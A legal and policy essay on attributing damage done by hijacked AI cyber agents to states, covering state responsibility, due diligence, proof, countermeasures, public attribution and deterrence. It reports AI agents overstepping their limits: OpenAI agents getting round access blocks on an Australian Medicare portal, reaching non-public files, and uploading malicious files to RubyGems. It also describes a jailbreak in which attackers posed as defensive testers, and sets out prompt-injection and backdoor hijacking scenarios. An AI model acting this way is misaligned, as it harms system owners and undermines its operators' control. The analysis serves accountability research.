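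The difference between Articles 5 and 8 could decide whether a hijacked agent's act is attributed to the state. Suppose a contractor runs State A's agent and the agent damages the port after reading State C's text. If State A's law empowers the contractor to conduct such operations for the government, Article 7 applies and the unauthorised damage can still be State A's act. If State A merely gave a private company lawful instructions, then under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, State A generally doesn't bear the risk that the company will carry them out unlawfully. But if State A has effective control of the operation, the act remains attributable to it even if someone ignored particular instructions. This gives governments a perverse incentive to use contractors and supervise them loosely, since doing so could reduce their legal exposure.

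A US programme ordered by presidential memorandum in August 2026 will soon make this problem less hypothetical. Authorised companies will conduct surveillance and disruptive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum forbids operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to reach the level of a use of force, but Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that it does not exclude AI agents.

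Federal control and oversight would make it difficult for the United States to disown an operation under this programme. The authorisation might bring a company within Article 5, and federal direction of a particular operation could satisfy Article 8. If a criminal group or a rival government hijacked the company's agent, the United States would face much the same argument as State A. Attribution would depend on the contract, the authorising law and how closely officials supervised the operation.

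A company could also attack people who turn out to work for a state, because the programme assumes that companies may target a criminal group unless US intelligence agencies can clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs, a way to shut agents down, a narrower set of targets and reports to Congress when an operation exceeds its limits. These measures would reduce the chance of a hijacking, and the logs and reports would also help show which orders came from the government.

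### The rules applied to States A and C

The table gives the likely attribution of the damage, assuming State B can prove the facts. In the intentional-operation and overreach rows, State C played no part. In the other rows, State C's own officers carried out the hijacking unless otherwise stated.

| What happened | State A, if the agent is a tool | State A, if the agent is like an organ | State C |
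|---|---|---|---|
| State A intended the damage | Its act (Article 4) | Its act (Article 4) | Not its act |
| Prompt injection during State A's mission | Not its act if control passed to State C, though Gaeta's view of tools points the other way | Its act (Articles 4 and 7) | Its act (Article 4) if it intended or could foresee the damage |
| A trigger activates a backdoor in the model during State A's mission | Same as for prompt injection | Its act (Articles 4 and 7) | Its act (Article 4) if it intended or could foresee the damage |
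| A software backdoor gives State C live control | Probably not its act | Uncertain, and weaker the more completely State C had taken over | Its act (Article 4) |
| State C starts a new agent with stolen access | Not its act | Not its act, because nobody in State A deployed the agent | Its act (Article 4) |
| State C uses stolen access to redirect an agent on State A's mission | Probably not its act | Probably its act while State A's mission continues | Its act (Article 4) |
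| Overreach | Its act (Article 4) | Its act (Articles 4 and 7) | Not its act |
| Private hackers with State C's support hijack the agent | Depends on the method, as above | Depends on the method, as above | Its act only if it instructed them, had effective control of the operation (Article 8) or later adopted the act (Article 11) |

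## Duties to prevent misuse, proof and lawful responses

Even if the damage to the port is not State A's act, State A may have breached its due diligence duty. If so, State B can hold State A responsible for that breach.

### From the Corfu Channel to cyberspace

In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. Britain suggested that Albania had laid the mines, but mainly argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. It also argued that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. The International Court of Justice (1949) found neither account of who laid the mines proven, and never learned who did, but it accepted that Albania must have known about them. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and the minelayers must have spent at least two hours there, passing within about 500 metres of the coast.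 Because Albania knew about the mines and had not warned the ships, the court held it responsible for the explosions and the deaths.

A state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. This duty requires a reasonable effort, so a state that makes one and fails has not broken it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats the duty as binding in cyberspace too. It applies the duty to operations with serious consequences for another state and includes computer systems that a government controls abroad.

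Governments disagree about whether states have a binding duty to prevent the use of their territory for harmful cyber operations. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and others accept one. The African Union also refers to an "obligation of due diligence", but notes that developing countries may lack the money and expertise to carry it out, according to CCDCOE's *Due diligence*. Others, including Britain, Israel and New Zealand, doubt there is enough state practice to establish such a rule. They can point to a 2015 UN report in which government experts wrote only that states "should" not knowingly allow such use of their territory.

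The supporters have the better argument because the Corfu Channel principle was never limited to mines or the sea. The doubters need to explain why computers should be an exception. But if State A is one of the doubters, it may reject State B's claim.

### What the duty could require of State A

Most debates about cyber due diligence concern private hackers whose servers the government may not know about. State A has less excuse because it chose to run the agent and controls the systems the agent runs on.

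Stopping a harmful operation is the least disputed requirement. According to Chen and colleagues, the European members of the group behind the 2025 Sino-European report think a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful operation that comes from or passes through its infrastructure. If State A's staff see the agent deleting the port's records and can switch it off, they must do so. Letting it run until morning to protect a spying operation would be a breach even if State C had written the instructions.

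State A might also have to warn the port, as Albania should have warned the ships. A warning would expose the espionage, which is a strong reason for State A to keep quiet but not a good legal excuse. State A could send the warning through another government.

Tallinn Manual 2.0 covers what a state should have known as well as what it knew, because otherwise a state that never checked its agents could always claim ignorance. This standard gives operators a reason to monitor their agents. It would be hard for State A to argue that it could not have known an agent was being misused if its own monitoring software had flagged the agent an hour earlier.

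A duty to secure the agent in advance is more contested, because many lawyers reject a general duty to prevent harm before anyone knows of a particular threat. Some governments accept a narrower duty to take feasible measures against an identifiable risk. Prompt injection is an identifiable risk for anyone who runs an agent, so State A could reasonably be expected to test for it and to require human approval for destructive commands. If State A had done both and State C had hijacked the agent with an entirely new method, State A would probably not be in breach.

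Estonia went a little further in 2019, saying that states should strive to help an injured state identify, attribute or investigate a malicious operation, within the limits of their capacity (CCDCOE reproduces the statement). For State A, that would mean sharing at least some records.

A due diligence claim requires State B to show that State A knew, or should have known, about the harmful use of its systems. State B does not have to prove who hijacked the agent or settle whether a hijacked agent is more like a stolen tool or a disobedient soldier. The claim could fail if State C had copied a password and run everything from its own computers, because State A's infrastructure would hardly have been involved.

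State A might even prefer to face a due diligence claim, because admitting poor security is less damaging than being found responsible for an attack. State B therefore shouldn't settle for that claim if it can prove that State A's officers sent the agent.

### Who has to prove what

In an international court, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. State B would have to prove the damage and State A's connection to the agent. State A would have to prove any hijacking it relies on, and whichever of them accuses State C would have to prove State C's involvement.

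Chen and colleagues found no basis in current law for reversing the burden of proof, as some writers want, so that a state would have to prove its innocence whenever an attack came from its infrastructure. Their Chinese and European teams disagreed about disputes that never reach a court. The Chinese team thinks the victim state generally has to produce the evidence in those disputes too. The European team expects an accuser to support its claim, but would apply the formal burden of proof only in courts and similar bodies.

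Tracing a cyber operation to a government computer is "usually insufficient evidence" for attributing it to that government, according to a passage by the Tallinn experts that *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) quotes. An outsider may have taken over the computer. This rule does little to help State A, which has admitted that its cyber command ran the agent. It protects State C much more, because even if the hostile text came from a server in State C's foreign ministry, State B would still need evidence that State C's officials had put it there.

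International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues list four that lawyers commonly use.

| Standard | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Prima facie | Enough to support the claim unless the other side rebuts it |
| Preponderance of evidence | The claim is more convincing than the opposing case |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is highly probable |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No rational doubt remains |

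The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges such as genocide. For cyber operations, the prevailing view is a sliding scale, on which a state needs stronger proof for a more severe response. Governments have been vague about how much proof each response requires. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty" and Estonia for reasonable certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard of proof.

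In the earlier Bayesian example where State A could have forged its log, the probability that State A intended the operation was 60%. That might satisfy the preponderance standard, but not a higher one. State B can avoid this problem by choosing a claim that doesn't depend on intention, such as a violation of its sovereignty. The 4% probability of overreach then also counts towards State A's responsibility, as does the probability of any hijacking for which State A is legally responsible.

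If State B does need to prove intention, a judgment of November 2026 suggests that this could be hard. The International Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya (Amos, 2026, *The Court Finally Said the Word*). A court may infer genocidal intent only if it is the only reasonable inference from the evidence. It need not be the only intent, since an army can mean both to drive people out and to destroy them (Klamberg, 2026, *The Only Reasonable Inference*). Klamberg therefore wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation, and whether that explanation rules out the alleged intent.

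This test is useful for the port. Espionage doesn't rule out an intention to cause damage, because State A's officers could have wanted both. Even a genuine prompt injection doesn't rule out that intention if the officers had already ordered the damage. But genocide is about the gravest charge a state can face, so a court might accept less certainty about a damaged port.

### When State A withholds its logs

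In the Corfu Channel case, the court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But it also held that a state in Albania's position can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and may have to explain what it did to find out. Because a victim often can't collect evidence inside another state, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. State B has at least as good a case for this treatment, since it has no access to the cyber command's servers.

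Albania protested angrily when British ships swept the mines, but it did not protest about the minefield itself or open an investigation, and this counted against it. State A's conduct could count against it in the same way if it says that State C took over a military agent but has neither complained to State C nor looked for an intruder.

*Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, observes that indirect evidence was enough to prove Albania's knowledge and negligence, but would not have been enough to prove that Albania or Yugoslavia laid the mines or was complicit. It argues that relying on indirect evidence effectively shifted the burden of proof on the question of knowledge. A court might similarly infer that State A knew its agent was out of control, yet refuse to infer that State A had ordered the damage.

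Secrecy alone is also a weak basis for an inference. In the same case, Britain refused to give the court its secret naval orders, and the court drew no conclusion against Britain from the refusal. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice addressed Myanmar's non-co-operation as part of its discussion of evidential weight. State A's refusal should be treated the same way. It can strengthen other evidence against State A but shouldn't replace it.

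State B may have secrets of its own, such as an intercepted call between State A's officers. Nayak and colleagues think any workable system of accountability would need to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state can't test. State B might then have to drop an accurate accusation to protect a source.

State B could also break into State A's servers and copy the log. The International Court of Justice condemned the way Britain collected the mines from Albanian waters but still relied on them as evidence. The Chinese and European teams in Chen and colleagues' paper disagree about using illegally obtained evidence outside court. The Chinese team would not let a state base public attribution or a unilateral response on it. The European team would allow this if the attribution was correct, but would hold the state responsible for the break-in.

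### Proving three kinds of attribution separately

In October 2026, Malik and colleagues set out a framework that requires separate proof of technical, operational and command attribution. Proving one doesn't establish the others.

| Level | What an accuser has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several independent forensic clues indicate that a system under the state's effective control carried out the operation | Shared code and infrastructure connect the NotPetya attack of 2017 to Russia |
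| Operational | A deployment record identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system | No public record identifies who authorised Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges |
| Command | The commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use | The chain of command behind China's Volt Typhoon operation is undocumented |

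The separation is useful because it stops an accuser from treating a forensic match as proof of what a commander wanted. But Malik and colleagues don't discuss hijacking, and their levels fit it poorly. The technical level requires that the agent be under State A's effective control, which State A disputes. At the operational level, a record might show that an officer sent the agent to spy on the port but not who told it to do damage.

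The command level comes from the law on individual criminal responsibility. A commander who knows that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection knows of a general risk. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough, although the International Criminal Court's standard for military commanders is broader. State B can hold State A responsible without proving a commander's guilt. It doesn't need a deployment record either. If it did, State A could block the claim by hiding the record.

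The framework would work better with a further question about who controlled the agent when it did the damage. Investigators could then apply every level to State A and State C separately, and could find both responsible.

Malik and colleagues also propose a non-legal fourth level, in which a government notifies a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising such a system. The notice would include the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. If State A had told a committee before the damage that the agent was only to spy on the port, that would be better evidence than a log it produced afterwards, though the notice could be a cover story. In the comparison of six national arrangements, only the US congressional intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations run under intelligence rather than military authority.

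### State B's options

The legal risk to State B depends on which response it chooses.

| Response | Does State B need to know the author? | What if State B is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to stop and explain | No | It has broken no law |
| Retorsion | No | It has broken no law, but may pay a political price |
| Countermeasures | Yes, and the author must be a legally responsible state | It may have committed a wrongful act itself |
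| Necessity | No | An error about the author doesn't matter, but an error about the danger can make it responsible |
| Self-defence | It needs to know who attacked; lawyers disagree about whether that must be a state | Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake is an excuse |

State B should first ask State A to stop any agent still in its networks, preserve the model and logs, and share the hostile text and its source. It can ask State C for information too, as long as it doesn't present State A's accusation as a finding. A demand to stop and repair the wrong is also a legal step towards countermeasures.

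Retorsion means acts that are unfriendly but lawful. The International Law Commission's examples are restricting diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and ending voluntary aid. State B has to check its treaties first, since an embargo that violates a trade agreement isn't retorsion. Retorsion may be State B's best response while the cause of the damage is in dispute. It could expel State A's military attachés for the espionage that State A has admitted, without deciding who wrecked the port.

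#### Countermeasures

State B goes beyond unfriendly acts when it takes countermeasures, because it temporarily stops performing an obligation it owes State A. It might freeze assets that a treaty protects, or disable a server belonging to the cyber command. State B can't use countermeasures as punishment. They don't have to resemble the original wrong, but they must be proportionate, avoid force and be reversible as far as possible.

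State A's admitted espionage may not justify countermeasures. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) notes that lawyers generally don't consider cyber espionage unlawful in itself. But if a system sent only to map a foreign network unexpectedly damages it, Schmitt thinks the damage violates sovereignty.

Suppose State B disables State A's server and then discovers that State C had run the whole attack from its own computers with a stolen password. Under the commentary to Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment "does so at its own risk". State B may therefore owe State A reparation, even if the evidence looked convincing at the time.

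Most of the Tallinn experts accepted this rule, partly to discourage the spread of countermeasures. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, because states need to be able to defend themselves. Schmitt, who edited the manual, supports the stricter view because an innocent state would otherwise suffer the harm from another state's mistake. The possibility of hijacking makes that view more persuasive. State C may have attacked the port to provoke State B into hitting State A, and if that worked, an excuse for reasonable mistakes would leave State A without compensation.

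Chen and colleagues' two teams disagree about how much proof State B needs before it acts. The European team finds no fixed standard of proof in the law and relies on the risk of liability to make states careful. The Chinese team thinks the evidence should first meet a minimum threshold, though it is unclear whether anyone can define one.

If State B can prove that State A failed to stop the agent, it can lower its risk by basing the countermeasure on that failure. Who hijacked the agent then matters much less. The countermeasure would have to be proportionate to the failure, which may be less serious than the attack, and it would be lawful only if due diligence is a binding obligation.

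State B normally also has to announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. The Articles allow urgent countermeasures without these steps, and France, the Netherlands and the United States have argued against giving notice where it would make the response less likely to succeed. But when State A claims the agent was hijacked, even a day's notice would give it a last chance to produce evidence.

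If State B's operation against State A spreads and damages State C's networks, State B's right to take countermeasures against State A doesn't excuse the damage, because State C has its own rights.

#### Necessity

The plea of necessity suits an emergency in which nobody yet knows who is responsible. Suppose the agent is about to disable the cooling of dangerous chemicals at the port. If there is no other way to stop it, State B could shut down the relay server the agent is using, even if that server is in an uninvolved country.

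The plea of necessity has strict conditions. State B must face a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, its action must be the only way to protect that interest, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state. The justification lasts only as long as the danger. If State B misjudged the danger, or could have disconnected the port instead, it may be responsible for shutting down the server. It may also lose the plea if it contributed to the emergency, as could happen if the port's own defenders had planted the text that made the agent destructive.

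#### Self-defence

State B may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and confused shipping schedules alone would not qualify as one. Schmitt considers significant injuries or physical damage sufficient, but notes that states don't agree about less tangible harm. France also counts considerable economic damage.

If State C's private hackers had hijacked the agent, State B would also face a dispute about whether it can use self-defence against attackers who don't act for a state. The International Court of Justice and France take a restrictive view, while the Netherlands accepts self-defence against such attackers.

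The Tallinn experts would excuse a state's reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence, because failing to answer an armed attack can have extremely serious consequences. The International Court of Justice seemed to reject that excuse in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment. A state has no such excuse for a mistake about the law, such as treating minor damage as an armed attack.

State B must also show that it had no effective peaceful means of ending the attack. If State A had already switched off the agent and there was no sign of a further attack, State B would struggle to justify force against anyone.

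## Naming a culprit in public

State B can ask State A for an explanation or expel its attachés before knowing who intended the damage. But ships are waiting outside the port and reporters want to know why, so State B also has to decide what to say in public. It can name State A as the operator, name State C as the suspected hijacker, describe the attack without naming anyone, or say nothing.

### Four choices

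In *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2021), Florian Egloff and Max Smeets offer a framework for deciding whether to name a culprit in public. They group the considerations under intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical context and what the government will do after it names somebody. They argue that more public attribution isn't always better, and recommend "strategic, coordinated pragmatism", in which a government keeps a consistent goal but judges the risks case by case.

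State B should go through the framework twice, because it may have excellent intelligence about who ran the agent and very little about who directed it.

| Choice | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Name State A as the operator | State A has admitted it, so State B exposes no sources; it supports a demand for records | The public may hear only that State A attacked, and want retaliation |
| Name State C as the suspected hijacker | If true, State C loses its cover and other victims can look for its methods | Much of the evidence comes from State A; a mistake would wrong an innocent state and help a guilty one |
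| Describe the attack only | Other ports can search for the same hostile text; State B keeps its options open | Journalists and experts will supply a name |
| Say nothing | Investigators can watch an intruder who is still inside; State A may co-operate more readily in private | Other ports get no warning; somebody else may reveal the attack first |

A company that publicly accuses a country of spying may lose sales there, but the accusation can also advertise the company's skill at catching spies.

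### Anthropic and GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage, and said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. By Anthropic's account, the hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. The model then did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. The group got into a small number of its roughly thirty targets.

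Anthropic described the stages of the operation in some detail. But it published no internet addresses, file hashes or other technical traces that potential victims could search for, and it didn't explain how it had connected the group to the Chinese state. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the omission of the traces. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the model than everybody else did. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first said the agent made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said it made thousands of requests, often several per second.

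The doubts about autonomy look weaker now, because attackers have run far more automated operations in 2026. The missing evidence about China is still a problem. Anthropic's transcripts are very good evidence of what the hackers asked Claude to do, but they would rarely show who employed the hackers. Outsiders therefore had to trust Anthropic on the most serious accusation, that the hackers worked for China. Nobody showed that it was wrong, but China could deny it without addressing any specific evidence.

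### Taiwan and the unnamed hackers

In August 2026, Taiwan's government described an attack without naming a culprit. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs blamed "overseas hackers" who had used AI agents against government agencies in July, and commented only after the Financial Times had reported the case, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

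Most of the detail came from Dream, the Israeli AI company that discovered the operation. Over four days, the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 user accounts and extracted 2,500 personnel records, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). A Reuters story carried by Ynet, *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026), listed the justice ministry and the nuclear safety agency among the targets. Experts suspected hackers from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm the origin.

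TechRadar named a culprit anyway, telling its readers on the same day that "China launched" the attack. Coverage also described the attack as more autonomous than the ministry did. Experts called it the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, while the ministry described "a hybrid approach" in which hackers combined conventional operations with agents.

Taiwan's caution was reasonable if it lacked proof, and it meant the government didn't have to defend an accusation. But "overseas" could describe the hackers, their employer or a rented server, so it gave readers who already suspected China no reason to reconsider. If State B describes the damage without naming anyone, it should say that it hasn't established who directed the agent. Otherwise people will probably assume it is hinting at someone.

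### Australia and OpenAI's agents

Australia named the operator when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The transcript, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), is a good example of explaining an agent's task as well as its actions. Albanese said that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. The portal repeatedly blocked the model, so it tried other routes, reached non-public files and wrote files to the server. He said there was no evidence so far that anybody's personal information was affected, and that investigations were continuing.

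A journalist still asked whether a state actor was behind it. Australia's answer to that kind of question depended heavily on OpenAI. The prime minister's department (PM&C) issued *Terms of Reference* for a review on the same day. The document describes "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" and gives OpenAI's reporting as the origin of the review.

OpenAI agreed about the operator. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, it said its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to", and apologised. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the models had done so "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry Over Agents' Access* (2026). Kwon's wording is more useful for attribution because it means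 that this was overreach, whereas nearly every intrusion is unauthorised.

The two sides argued mainly about the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, only on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency didn't contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

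By then, saying nothing was becoming risky. The tabled documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Hours before Albanese spoke, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published evidence of agents trying to hack three public data services, including an Australian government site. Aleinikov's *Rogue AI Agents Hacked a Government Website* (2026) explains that the agents had reached the sites through urlquery.net, a free service that checks whether web addresses are safe. Outsiders could trace the agents' activity through the service's scan records, which neither OpenAI nor Australia controlled.

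Some details remain inconsistent. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model stole login credentials from the Medicare system. The date also depends on location. The breach happened on 18 June in the United States and in the early hours of 19 June in eastern Australia, so a public statement should give the time zone.

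Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review in November but did not publish the findings. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, and protections for companies that disclose them. The recommendations also raise the possibility of a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such an offence, like a due diligence claim between states, would not require proof that anyone intended the harm.

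The two kinds of reform could conflict, because a company that might face prosecution has more reason to keep quiet or to let its lawyers choose every word of its notice. The proposed protections for disclosure are therefore important, but they should cover only the act of reporting, not the harm itself.

### AI companies as witnesses

Anthropic was a witness to someone else's operation in the GTG-1002 case, while OpenAI was both witness and operator in the Australian case. Each company held records that nobody else had. Investigators need to know which role a company played before they decide how much to rely on it.

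A company's statements deserve more weight when they damage it than when they protect it. OpenAI had little to gain from falsely admitting that its models broke into a government portal. But its finding that no personal information was involved helped the company, so the Australian Signals Directorate was right to help carry out a separate forensic investigation.

The company also decides which incidents are worth reporting. OpenAI's agents had tried to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI judged this case to be below its threshold for disclosure because the access "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI told the institute on 24 September, two weeks after its email to Services Australia. OpenAI may have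 been right, but a victim would want to make that judgment itself.

Anthropic told the same parliamentary committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic chose the search terms and read the results itself. In July it had disclosed that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but it did not name them publicly, so outsiders have little to check.

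Outsiders can sometimes find the operator without the AI company's help. In September 2026, a group of researchers that included the non-profit Nightingale traced an attack on RubyGems, a service that hosts software libraries, to OpenAI's agents. The agents had opened many accounts in May and uploaded more than 100 malicious files, which turned a documentation site into a tool for collecting web pages. OpenAI then explained why, saying the agents were not supposed to have web access and had used the service as a makeshift browser (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*). The researchers also found at least six attempts to exploit a flaw that could expose other users' keys, and couldn't completely rule out that one had worked.

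Companies also have commercial reasons to speak. A company that reports catching a spy agency using its model makes the model look powerful and itself look careful. The report may still be true, but these incentives are a reason to ask for the traces that Beaumont wanted.

Government contracts create another conflict. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that prepared the way for their AI models to run on classified systems. Just Security notes press reports from June suggesting that Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If State A's agent ran on a model from a company with such contracts, secrecy rules might stop the company from telling State B what its logs contain. If the company accused one of State A's rivals, the rival could easily cite those contracts to dismiss even an accurate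 report.

A company that makes a public attribution should state its role, any contract it has with a government involved, and which logs it searched and for what period. It should give the underlying records to an examiner who doesn't depend on it for money or access. If the records are too sensitive to publish, the examiner can at least say whether they support each finding.

### An independent attribution body

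In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent international organisation to investigate state cyberattacks and publish the evidence, and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Stateless Attribution*, a report published that year by the research organisation RAND and written by Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, proposed a consortium of technical experts from companies and universities. Governments would not be members, so that no state could steer the findings.

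Such a body could help State B by checking the port's records, looking for the hostile text elsewhere and comparing State A's account with outside evidence. A state without a large intelligence service would benefit most, and State A would find it harder to dismiss a neutral finding as propaganda.

Leaving governments out makes attribution harder, though, because some of the best evidence comes from intelligence services. AI companies can also have conflicts of interest as members, now that their own agents break into other people's systems. A company would have to withdraw from any case in which it had operated the agent, supplied the model or worked for a government involved.

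The comparison with nuclear inspectors is also weaker than it looks. IAEA inspectors enter a country under agreements its government has accepted, and they can compare declared stocks of nuclear material with what they find. State A has declared no list of its agents, so an inspector would have nothing to check State A's logs against.

A cyber body could more realistically take on the narrower task of verifying evidence. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not name the attacker in its report. A cyber body could similarly certify that a hostile text existed before the damage, or that a log matches a fingerprint State A had already published. State B would still have to judge who directed the agent, but both sides would have less room to dispute these facts.

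### What the United Nations can do

The UN has two arrangements that State B could use, though neither investigates incidents. One is a global directory of contact points, running since May 2024, in which participating governments list diplomatic and technical officials for other governments to contact about a cyber incident. State B could use it to ask State A to stop the agent and preserve its records. Australia's experience with an email in a public inbox shows the value of a known contact, but the directory is for governments and wouldn't have given OpenAI a better address. A contact can also acknowledge a request without sending anything further.

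The second arrangement is the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on state behaviour in cyberspace. States agreed on its design in July 2025, and in 2026 it replaced a series of temporary working groups. Governments use it to discuss threats, rules, international law and help for countries with fewer resources. The forum decides by consensus, so State A could block a decision it disliked.

Neither arrangement can compel State A to open a secret AI agent's logs. The UN Security Council could order an investigation, but a permanent member could veto it, and even an order wouldn't guarantee that the cyber command handed over every record. In practice, an outside examiner would see the logs only with State A's consent. State A is most likely to agree if the examiner sees a limited set of entries under the kind of advance commitment described earlier, and if refusing would harm it more than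 disclosing those entries.

Governments could still use the Global Mechanism to agree in advance on which records a state should preserve after it claims a hijacking, how quickly it should answer, and how to choose an examiner. The agreement would be voluntary, but if State A broke it, State B could point to the broken promise.

### A statement for State B

Suppose that State B has matched the commands in State A's log with the port's own records. The hostile text came from a web page, and an independent archive holds a copy dated before the damage. Nobody has identified the person who posted it. State A has publicly accused State C. State B could then say:

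> On 3 March, local time, an AI agent belonging to State A's military cyber command damaged our port's scheduling system. We have high confidence that the agent was State A's, because State A has admitted it and its log matches our own records of the attack. State A says that it sent the agent to spy and that a third party redirected it. Shortly before the damage, the agent read a web page containing an instruction to disable the port. The page existed before the attack, but we do not know who wrote it or whether it caused the damage. State A may have intended the damage, a third party may have directed it, or the agent may have exceeded its orders. We have low confidence in any conclusion about which of these happened. State A has accused State C, but we have seen no independent evidence of this and do not adopt the accusation. Our legal position is that State A must answer for damage by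 an agent its officers sent into our port, even if another state is also responsible. We have asked State A to stop any agent still in our networks, preserve the model and all logs, and let a neutral examiner see its officers' instructions. We will publish what we learn by 3 April and correct any errors.

The statement's opening distinguishes who operated the agent from who directed it, because many people will read only the first few lines. The statement then gives each finding its own confidence level, so that strong evidence about the agent doesn't make a guess about its orders sound equally solid. The legal position has no confidence level because it is an argument about rules, and some people will probably disagree with it even if everybody accepts the facts.

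State B could add that it thinks one explanation is more likely than the others. Under US intelligence standards, analysts are supposed to distinguish how likely something is from how confident they are in that judgment. State B might think it more likely than not that State A wanted the damage, but have low confidence because State A controlled the best evidence. If State B gave only a figure of 60%, readers would not know that its confidence was low.

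The statement mentions State C only because State A has already accused it in public. If the accusation were private, State B should leave out the name and question State C through diplomats. Repeating an untested accusation, even with a warning, would give anyone making a false claim of hijacking much of the publicity they need.

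## Deterrence when intention is uncertain

Other governments will judge from State B's response what they could do without being punished. Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker not to attack. State B can rely on punishment, by threatening to retaliate after an attack, or on denial, by making attacks fail or gain little.

Denial works even when the defender can't tell what anyone intended. If the port can restore its scheduling records from an offline copy within an hour, neither State A nor State C gains much by destroying them. The copy also limits the damage from overreach, which threats can't deter directly because nobody decides to cause it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) predicts that AI will favour defenders in the long term, and notes that Hugging Face detected its intruders almost instantly with the help of AI agents. But the intruders still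 took private data, so denial requires more than detection.

To punish an attack, State B has to know who acted and whether they meant to. A threat deters State A only to the extent that attacking makes punishment more likely. If State B would punish State A for anything its AI agents did, State A would gain less by holding back, because State C could still get it punished by hijacking one of those agents.

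### How doubt about the attacker weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a defender that can't be sure who attacked it.

1. Chance may give one of several possible attackers an opportunity. That attacker knows its own gain from attacking, *x*, and decides whether to attack. Retaliation would cost it 1.
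2. The defender receives a signal, meaning all its evidence about the incident, such as the target, the servers and the style of the code. Each attacker has its own chance of producing each signal. One possible signal is that nothing seems to have happened.
3. The defender uses Bayes' rule to calculate *b*, the probability that a particular suspect attacked, and decides whether to retaliate. Hitting the right suspect gains it *y*, which is less than 1, and hitting the wrong one loses it 1 − *y*.

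The defender therefore retaliates against a suspect when *b* is greater than 1 − *y*. An attacker attacks when *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its own chance of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that their model always has exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player can improve on alone.

The defender can err in three ways, by seeing an attack where there was none, missing a real one, or blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998 US investigators at first blamed Iraq when three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into military networks. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

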